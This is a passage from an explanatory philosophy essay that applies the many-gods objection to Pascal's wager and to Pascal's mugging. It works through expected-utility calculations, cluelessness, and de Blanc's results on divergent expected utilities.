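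The reason Islam comes first in the example is more worrying. Peter thinks Islam, Mormonism and Hinduism are equally probable and gives them equally good heavens. Islam ranks above the other two only because he gives it a hell twice as bad. A preacher could therefore raise a religion's ranking by describing worse torments, as long as listeners didn't find the religion less believable as a result.

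Bartha has also proposed treating the wager as a series of decisions, an approach he calls deliberational dynamics. Pascal's advice is meant to strengthen belief, so a person who follows it will face the wager again with different probabilities. Bartha models this on natural selection. In each round, gods who were good bets in the previous round gain probability at the expense of the others, and it is reasonable to settle on a set of beliefs only if further rounds would leave it unchanged. Jealous gods, who reward only their own followers, then drive out generous ones, because there is nothing to gain by wagering for a god who saves everyone.

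For example, suppose there are two jealous gods, the value of a bet on each is proportional to his probability, and each round multiplies a god's probability by the value of the bet on him. If one god starts out twice as probable as the other, he is four times as probable after one round and sixteen times as probable after two. A small lead grows to near-certainty without any new evidence, which many people will see as wishful thinking. Bartha argues that the approach answers some of the more complex versions of the many-gods objection, but he grants that it raises new challenges. The approach also doesn't help someone who can't tell which god is more probable to begin with.

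### Which god is more probable?

In 1989, William Lycan and Schlesinger argued that Pascal's God is more probable than his rivals because he is simpler. Scientists often have several theories that fit the data equally well, and they prefer the simplest. The idea of an "absolutely perfect" being is very simple, since all of God's traditional attributes follow from it. A god who cares about sidewalk cracks raises further questions, such as why he cares and how many cracks he wants, and every answer makes the hypothesis more complicated.

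This is a good argument against the god of sidewalk cracks, but it is about God's nature, and the wager depends on whom God saves. A perfect being who saves only Christians is no simpler a hypothesis than one who saves only those who follow the evidence. Duncan argues that perfection may even count against Pascal's God, because a perfectly good being wouldn't deny people salvation over an honest mistake.

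Duncan first works out how much more probable the Christian-favoring god would have to be. He replaces ∞ with H, a finite number large enough to dwarf any worldly value. (Hájek objects that a perfect God would surely offer something better than any finite reward. Duncan replies that H only represents the idea that salvation outweighs everything else, and isn't a measurement of it.) Let c be the probability of the Christian-favoring god and s the probability of the skeptic-favoring god. The Christian wins H if the first exists, and the unbeliever wins H if the second does, so the Christian's expected advantage in the afterlife is

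(c × H) − (s × H) = (c − s) × H

Every other cell for these two bettors contains a worldly value. Multiply each by its probability, subtract the Christian's total from the unbeliever's, and call the result f, the net worldly cost of belief. Christianity is a better bet than unbelief when (c − s) × H is greater than f, or in other words when

c − s > f / H

Duncan suggests probabilities of 0.00002 for c and 0.00001 for s. Suppose also that f is 100 and H is one billion. The gap between the probabilities is 0.00001, and the threshold is 100 divided by one billion, or 0.0000001. The gap is a hundred times the threshold, so belief has the higher expected value. The Christian accepts a worldly loss of 100 for an expected gain of 10,000, although she thinks there is only one chance in 50,000 that her god exists.

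If the two probabilities are swapped, unbelief is just as clearly the better choice. As H grows, the threshold shrinks until what a believer gives up hardly matters and the choice depends only on whether c is greater than s. The probability tie-break uses the same comparison, so Duncan's next argument doesn't depend on his use of a finite reward.

The New Testament supports the Christian-favoring god, and no scripture supports the other. Duncan grants that this is a reason to think c is greater, but he considers it very weak evidence. The Gospels contradict one another in places, and he says they were written decades after the events by people who weren't eyewitnesses. Other religions also have their own scriptures and miracles.

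Duncan then gives a moral argument on the other side. Both gods deny salvation to people whose beliefs are morally innocent, so both are unlikely to be perfectly good, and he puts the probability of each at a small fraction of one percent at most. The philosopher Philip Quinn had defended such gods by arguing that nobody deserves an infinite reward, so salvation is a gift and those who don't receive it have no complaint. Duncan replies with the example of a teacher who gives Halloween candy to every child except one, because she dislikes that child's red hair. None of the children had earned candy, but the teacher still acted wrongly.

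He then argues that the skeptic-favoring god is the less unjust of the two. The wager is for people who lack sufficient evidence for God, so those who don't believe respect the evidence, while those who believe go beyond it. A god who hides the evidence and then rewards unbelievers is strange, but at least he rewards a kind of virtue. It seems harder to justify hiding the evidence and then rewarding people who believe anyway.

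So the scriptural evidence favors one god and the moral argument favors the other, and both probabilities are tiny. Duncan concludes that nobody can judge such small probabilities precisely enough to say which is larger. This is his modest version of the many-gods objection. He doesn't claim that the two gods are equally probable, or that any possible god is enough to defeat the wager.

Proposing a different god doesn't help defenders much. A god who saves all theists, as Jordan's ecumenical wager might suggest, is less arbitrary than one who saves only Christians, but he loses most scriptural support, because scriptures usually promise salvation to their own followers. Dropping the assumption that God is good would answer the moral argument, but a morally flawed god who favors Christians isn't the god of the New Testament, so the New Testament doesn't support him either.

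Duncan's argument is persuasive for people who share his moral views. He admits that many believers think God's morality is quite unlike ours, though he finds this implausible. One of these believers might give the Christian-favoring god a probability of one in a hundred and the skeptic-favoring god one in a million. She wouldn't need precise estimates to conclude that Christianity is a far better bet than unbelief. But she would still have to compare Christianity with Islam, and having a scripture gives Christianity no advantage there because Islam has one too.

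## The same objection against Pascal's mugging

Much of the dispute over rival gods arises because infinite rewards don't follow ordinary arithmetic. The reward in Pascal's mugging is finite, so an objector has to prove something different.

### The mugger's offer

The writer Eliezer Yudkowsky named the problem in an October 2007 blog post, *Pascal's Mugging*. In the post, a stranger demands five dollars and threatens, if refused, to use "magic powers from outside the Matrix" to simulate and kill 3↑↑↑↑3 people. The arrows are the computer scientist Donald Knuth's notation for very large numbers. The number 3↑↑3 is 7,625,597,484,987; 3↑↑↑3 is a tower of exponents containing that many threes; and 3↑↑↑↑3 is vastly larger still.

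The mugger needs a number that is huge but quick to write. Yudkowsky was thinking of Solomonoff induction, a formal version of Occam's razor that assigns lower probability to hypotheses that take longer computer programs to describe. Describing magic powers takes a long program, so the mugger's story starts out very improbable. But raising the number of victims from a thousand to 3↑↑↑↑3 hardly lengthens the program, so the stakes grow much faster than the probability shrinks.

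The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Pascal's mugging* (2009) turns the problem into a short dialogue with Pascal as the victim. The mugger has forgotten his gun, so he offers to pay Pascal ten times the value of his wallet tomorrow if Pascal hands it over now. Pascal puts the chance that the mugger will keep his promise at one in a thousand. The mugger then offers two thousand times the value, and Pascal sensibly answers that he is much less likely to receive 20,000 livres than 100.

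The mugger now claims to be an Operator of the Seventh Dimension, who can grant any finite amount of happiness. Pascal thinks that two happy days are exactly twice as good as one, without limit. He puts the probability that the man has such powers at one in a quadrillion, and the probability that he will also use them to keep any promise he makes at one in 10 quadrillion. The ten livres in the wallet are worth one happy day, which the mugger calls 1 Util, and he offers 1,000 quadrillion happy days in return. The expected gain is

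(10¹⁸ × 10⁻¹⁶) − 1 = 99 Utils

and Pascal hands over his wallet. He mentions that critics of his wager have made him doubt infinite values, but the mugger assures him that his powers are "strictly finite".

With a finite reward, a better chance of it has a higher expected utility than a worse one, so nobody needs a probability tie-break. But a finite reward also means that not every positive probability is enough to justify handing over the wallet. Had Pascal said the probability was one in 10¹⁹, the same offer would have been worth a tenth of a Util and he should have kept his wallet, though the mugger could then have promised more.

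### Rival muggers and opposite possibilities

In Pascal's mugging, the counterpart of Diderot's imam is a second mugger who can make the same promise for the same wallet. Pascal can't pay both, but that doesn't give him a reason to pay neither, just as the existence of two jealous gods doesn't give him a reason to be an unbeliever. To justify keeping his wallet, he needs a hypothesis on which paying has the opposite effect, such as that some being rewards only those who refuse to pay, or punishes those who pay. This being plays the same role as the skeptic-favoring god in the original wager.

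Yudkowsky made the comparison with rival gods himself. He thought "an Allah for every Christ and a Zeus for every Allah" easily disposed of the original wager, because one can argue that infinite utilities all cancel out. (Under the usual rules the result is undefined, as Martin's table showed.) He argued that in the finite case any slight difference between the probabilities would remain, and 3↑↑↑↑3 lives would magnify it until it outweighed everything else. He also wondered whether he had an instinct to resist arguments "anyone could make", which is nearly Diderot's complaint.

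Some of his readers thought the opposing possibilities cancelled in the finite case too. One asked why refusing should make the deaths more likely rather than less. This reader wrote that typing QWERTYUIOP might cause immense suffering in some world outside our own, but nobody avoids typing it. A later blog post, *re pascals mugging* (2023), applies the argument to Bostrom's figures. Since nothing shows that the mugger can keep his promise, Pascal should think paying is as likely to bring him 1,000 quadrillion miserable days as happy ones.

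Hiller and Hasan (2023), in *How to Save Pascal (and Ourselves) From the Mugger*, develop this into a "many muggers" response, modelled explicitly on the many-gods objection. They continue Bostrom's dialogue by having a stranger come to Pascal's aid. The stranger suggests that one of the mugger's companions might give Pascal 1,000 quadrillion days of bliss for refusing the mugger. The mugger calls this outlandish, but his own argument depends on giving outlandish possibilities some probability.

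Hiller and Hasan think the mugger's trick is to draw attention to the remote possibilities on only one side of the choice. For all Pascal can tell, his wallet is as likely to grow wings and land in the mugger's sink if he hands it over as it is to grow wings and land in his own sink if he keeps it. They think he can match every remote benefit of paying with an equally probable, equally large benefit of refusing, and then ignore both.

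They don't recommend ignoring small probabilities in general. A car journey, for example, has a slight chance of making the climate worse and a smaller chance of making it better, so the driver should count the difference.

### How exact the balance must be

Suppose the reward is 10³⁰ units and paying the mugger costs 5. Let the probability that the mugger delivers the reward be 10⁻²⁰, and the probability of an equal reward for refusing be 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰.

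| | Expected reward | Cost | Expected utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pay | 10³⁰ × 10⁻²⁰ = 10,000,000,000 | 5 | 9,999,999,995 |
| Refuse | 10³⁰ × 0.9 × 10⁻²⁰ = 9,000,000,000 | 0 | 9,000,000,000 |

The opposite possibility removes nine tenths of the mugger's advantage, and paying is still ahead by about a billion units. If p is the probability of the reward for paying and q the probability of the reward for refusing, paying is the better choice whenever

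p − q > 5 / 10³⁰

This is Duncan's condition for choosing between two gods, except that the stake is a wallet rather than a life of faith. For the objection to block payment, p can exceed q by at most 5 × 10⁻³⁰, about one part in two billion of p. If the mugger promises ten times as much, the permitted gap becomes ten times smaller. Finding more possibilities on either side doesn't relax this requirement, because their combined probabilities must balance just as closely.

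An imbalance the other way also causes a problem. If q were 1.1 × 10⁻²⁰, refusing would win by about a billion units, and Pascal would keep his wallet. But he would be keeping it to please a hypothetical being, and he should pay a fortune to be able to refuse if he had to. The ordinary reason for refusing, that the money is worth having, decides the matter only if the two sides cancel almost perfectly.

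Other hypotheses can also compete with the mugger's without being its opposite. If five dollars spent elsewhere had a slightly better chance of doing as much good, paying the mugger would be a mistake by his own arithmetic. Kokotajlo (2018), in *Tiny Probabilities of Vast Utilities*, thinks there are fairly good arguments that paying him doesn't have the higher expected utility. *Fundamental Physics, Existential Risks and Human Futures* (2026) similarly advises that before acting on a speculative risk because the product of its probability and impact is large, we should look for other hypotheses whose product is as large or larger. That is sound advice, but someone who follows it may only end up spending the money on a more plausible long shot.

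### What the mugger's word is worth

The obvious reason to think the mugger's story more probable than its opposite is that he has told it, whereas nobody has promised Pascal anything for refusing. Bostrom's mugger insists that his word must count for something, however little. One of Yudkowsky's readers likewise argued against cancellation that people keep their word more often than chance would dictate. If the two stories were equally probable beforehand, the mugger's speech would have to make his own more probable than the other by only one part in two billion for paying to be the better choice in the numerical example.

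However, the mugger stands to gain from what he says. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace worked out the effect of such a motive early in the nineteenth century, in *A Philosophical Essay on Probabilities*. In his example, somebody draws one number from an urn of a thousand, and a witness who lies one time in ten announces that it was 79. If the witness has no reason to prefer one false number to another, the probability that he is right is 90 percent. If he profits from announcing 79, and names it in one out of nine lies, the probability falls to 7.5 percent. That is still higher than the 0.1 percent probability that 79 had before he spoke, so even this witness's word is evidence for it.

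Hiller and Hasan go further and argue that the mugger's speech should make Pascal less confident that the man has any powers at all. By Bayes' theorem, this follows if he would be less likely to ask for the wallet with the powers than without them. They think he would be, because someone who can grant quadrillions of happy days hardly needs ten livres, while an ordinary swindler does.

This is convincing about the mugger's powers, but the choice depends on whether a being who rewards payment is more likely than one who rewards refusal. Lowering the probability of the first doesn't make the two equally likely. One could extend the argument by supposing that the mugger is testing Pascal, since a powerful being has more reason to make an absurd offer if it wants to see whether people can resist than if it needs small change. One of Yudkowsky's readers suggested that the threat might be a test,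 but another saw no obvious reason why anyone would torture people only if the victim did pay.

So there are considerations on both sides, and none of them is quantified. Russell's *Planning for Pascal's Mugging* (2022) continues the story with a friend, Arnauld, who advises Pascal to allow for mistakes about his own expected utilities. Pascal has good reason to listen, because he needs to get probabilities right to one part in two billion.

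### When do unknown effects cancel?

The philosopher Hilary Greaves's *Cluelessness* (2016) examines when people may treat the unknown effects of their actions as cancelling out. Her example is helping an old lady across the road. This delays other people by a few seconds, which changes which children they conceive, and those children's lives affect the world for centuries. Greaves doesn't think the good and bad effects actually balance out. In a random walk, where each step goes forward or backward by chance, the distance from the start tends to grow with the number of steps. The gap between the good and bad effects of helping should tend to grow in the same way as the effects accumulate.

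For every story in which helping the old lady leads to a murderous dictator in the twenty-second century, there is an exact counterpart in which not helping her does. Neither is more plausible, so a reasonable person gives them equal probability. Their expected values then cancel, and the stories make no difference to the decision. Greaves calls this simple cluelessness and doesn't consider it a serious problem.

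The argument relies on a principle of indifference, which assigns equal probabilities to possibilities when the evidence favors none of them. Without restrictions, the principle contradicts itself. Someone who knows only that a book's cover is a single color could give red a probability of one half, because the cover is either red or not red, or a much lower probability, because red is one of many colors. Greaves admits that nobody has yet found the right restrictions, but she thinks the principle clearly applies to the old lady's case.

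In complex cluelessness, there are substantial reasons on both sides and no clear way to weigh them. Greaves's example is a charity that supplies bednets against malaria. Saving children affects the size of the population, and there are serious arguments both that a larger population is good and that it is bad. These arguments aren't symmetrical, and no plausible principle makes two conclusions equally probable merely because the arguments about them are inconclusive.

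Typing QWERTYUIOP is a simple case on this account. The mugging also looks like a simple case until the mugger speaks, but after that his word, his motive and the possibility of a test are reasons of different kinds. Hiller and Hasan say that Pascal has no reason to assign a greater overall expected value to one side. Even if they are right, cancellation requires the two sides to be equal, and being unable to rank them doesn't show that they are.

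Greaves considers representing such uncertainty by a set of probability functions instead of one. Some of Pascal's functions might make p larger than q, and others q larger than p. Under the most permissive rule she discusses, an act is permissible unless some alternative has higher expected utility on every function in the set. Pascal may then either keep his wallet or hand it over. Under a stricter rule, which forbids any act that an alternative beats on even one function, he may do neither. The objector's success under the permissive rule is modest, much like Duncan's conclusion that nobody can rank two very improbable gods.

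In *The Cluelessness Objection Revisited*, Yim argues that Greaves's distinction between simple and complex cases fails and that cluelessness is a worse problem than she believes. *Bracketing Cluelessness*, by Sylvester Kollin, Anthony DiGiovanni, Nicolas Macé and a co-author, develops ways to set aside consequences one is clueless about. If Pascal may set aside all magical consequences on those grounds, only the ten livres are left to consider, and he should keep them.

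### Sums that have no total

The comparison so far has involved a few possibilities with definite probabilities. But anyone who answers the mugger by introducing another being because it is possible will find it hard to exclude other possible beings, and once all of them are included, the expected utility may be undefined.

In Hiller and Hasan's dialogue, Pascal decides that the probability of receiving x promised days of bliss is 1 / (10⁶ × (x + 1,000)), and that the probability of the mugger promising exactly x days is 1/2ˣ. For each x, he multiplies the two probabilities by x days. The results add up to a tiny fraction of a day, so he refuses. Then the mugger introduces his boss and reports her assurance that, for a promise of x days, 2ˣ other muggers are silently promising the same. The factor of 2ˣ cancels the 1/2ˣ, so the terms of the sum approach one millionth instead of zero, which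 makes the total infinite. Pascal finds this story incredible and divides the sum by 1,000 quadrillion, but the total is still infinite.

Two months after Yudkowsky's post, Peter de Blanc (2007) proved a much more general result in *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions*. He models an agent's unknown environment as a function that takes the agent's action and returns an outcome, both represented by whole numbers. He assumes that the agent gives a positive probability to every computable function that fits its observations so far, and that these probabilities never fall below some positive computable function. He also assumes that the absolute value of the agent's utility never falls below some unbounded computable function of the outcome, a condition that every computable unbounded utility function meets. Under these assumptions, the expected utility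 of any action the agent hasn't yet tried is undefined.

De Blanc's proof lists all computer programs and defines B(j) as the largest number that any of the first j programs returns for a chosen new action. It then constructs hypotheses that agree with everything the agent has observed but assign that action a utility at least as large in size as B(j). The probabilities of these hypotheses have a computable lower bound, and B overtakes every computable function infinitely often. Infinitely many hypotheses therefore contribute a term of size 1 or more, so the expected utility sum doesn't converge.

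Adding opposite possibilities doesn't repair such a sum. Suppose paying and refusing each have infinitely many remote benefits, and every benefit adds 1 unit to the expected utility of its option. If we match the first benefit of paying with the first of refusing, the second with the second, and so on, everything cancels. If we instead match the second benefit of paying with the first of refusing, the third with the second, and so on, paying comes out one unit ahead. Hiller and Hasan would match benefits of equal size and probability. That rule is reasonable, but it adds to ordinary expected utility theory, and they present their answer as leaving that theory intact.

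In a follow-up, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009), de Blanc lists several ways to avoid the problem, including using a smaller set of hypotheses or using utilities that no program can compute. He thinks the simplest may be to put a limit on utility.

*Evaluating the Infinite* (2025) instead assigns different infinite values to different gambles. It expresses these values in terms of an infinite number ω. A chance p of a prize worth kω has the value pkω, so halving the chance halves the value. This makes it possible to compare some gambles that standard theory treats as equally infinite. But it would also make small differences in probability matter again, and the mugger exploits those differences.

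### Refusing without an opposite

Some replies to the mugger don't rely on an opposite possibility. If utility has a ceiling of, say, a billion Utils, Bostrom's one chance in 10 quadrillion is worth at most a ten-millionth of a Util, and Pascal should keep his wallet. But a ceiling also implies that beyond some point saving more lives adds almost no utility. Another reply is to treat sufficiently small probabilities as zero. But a person can divide any danger into tiny parts, such as the chance of being knocked out in each quadrillionth of a second, and ignoring every part would mean ignoring the whole danger.

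Pascal could also let his credence fall as the promise grows, as he did when the mugger offered 20,000 livres. Laplace had used this reply against the wager itself. He compared those who promise an infinity of happy lives in God's name to a witness who announces that the highest number in an urn has come up, and who profits from saying so. Suppose the witness lies one time in ten and names the highest number in half of his lies. If the urn holds n numbers, the probability that he is right is less than 1 / (1 + n/20). If he promises n happy lives, the expected number is n times that probability, which stays below 20 however large n becomes.

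Twenty happy lives would still be worth far more than a wallet. But if the witness tells the truth only one time in 10 quadrillion, Laplace's method gives an expected reward of less than a millionth of a second of happiness. The calculation depends on his assumption that every number in the urn was equally likely at the start, so the highest of n numbers had a probability of 1/n. This assumption fails under Solomonoff induction, because 3↑↑↑↑3 has such a short description that its probability is far higher than one in 3↑↑↑↑3.
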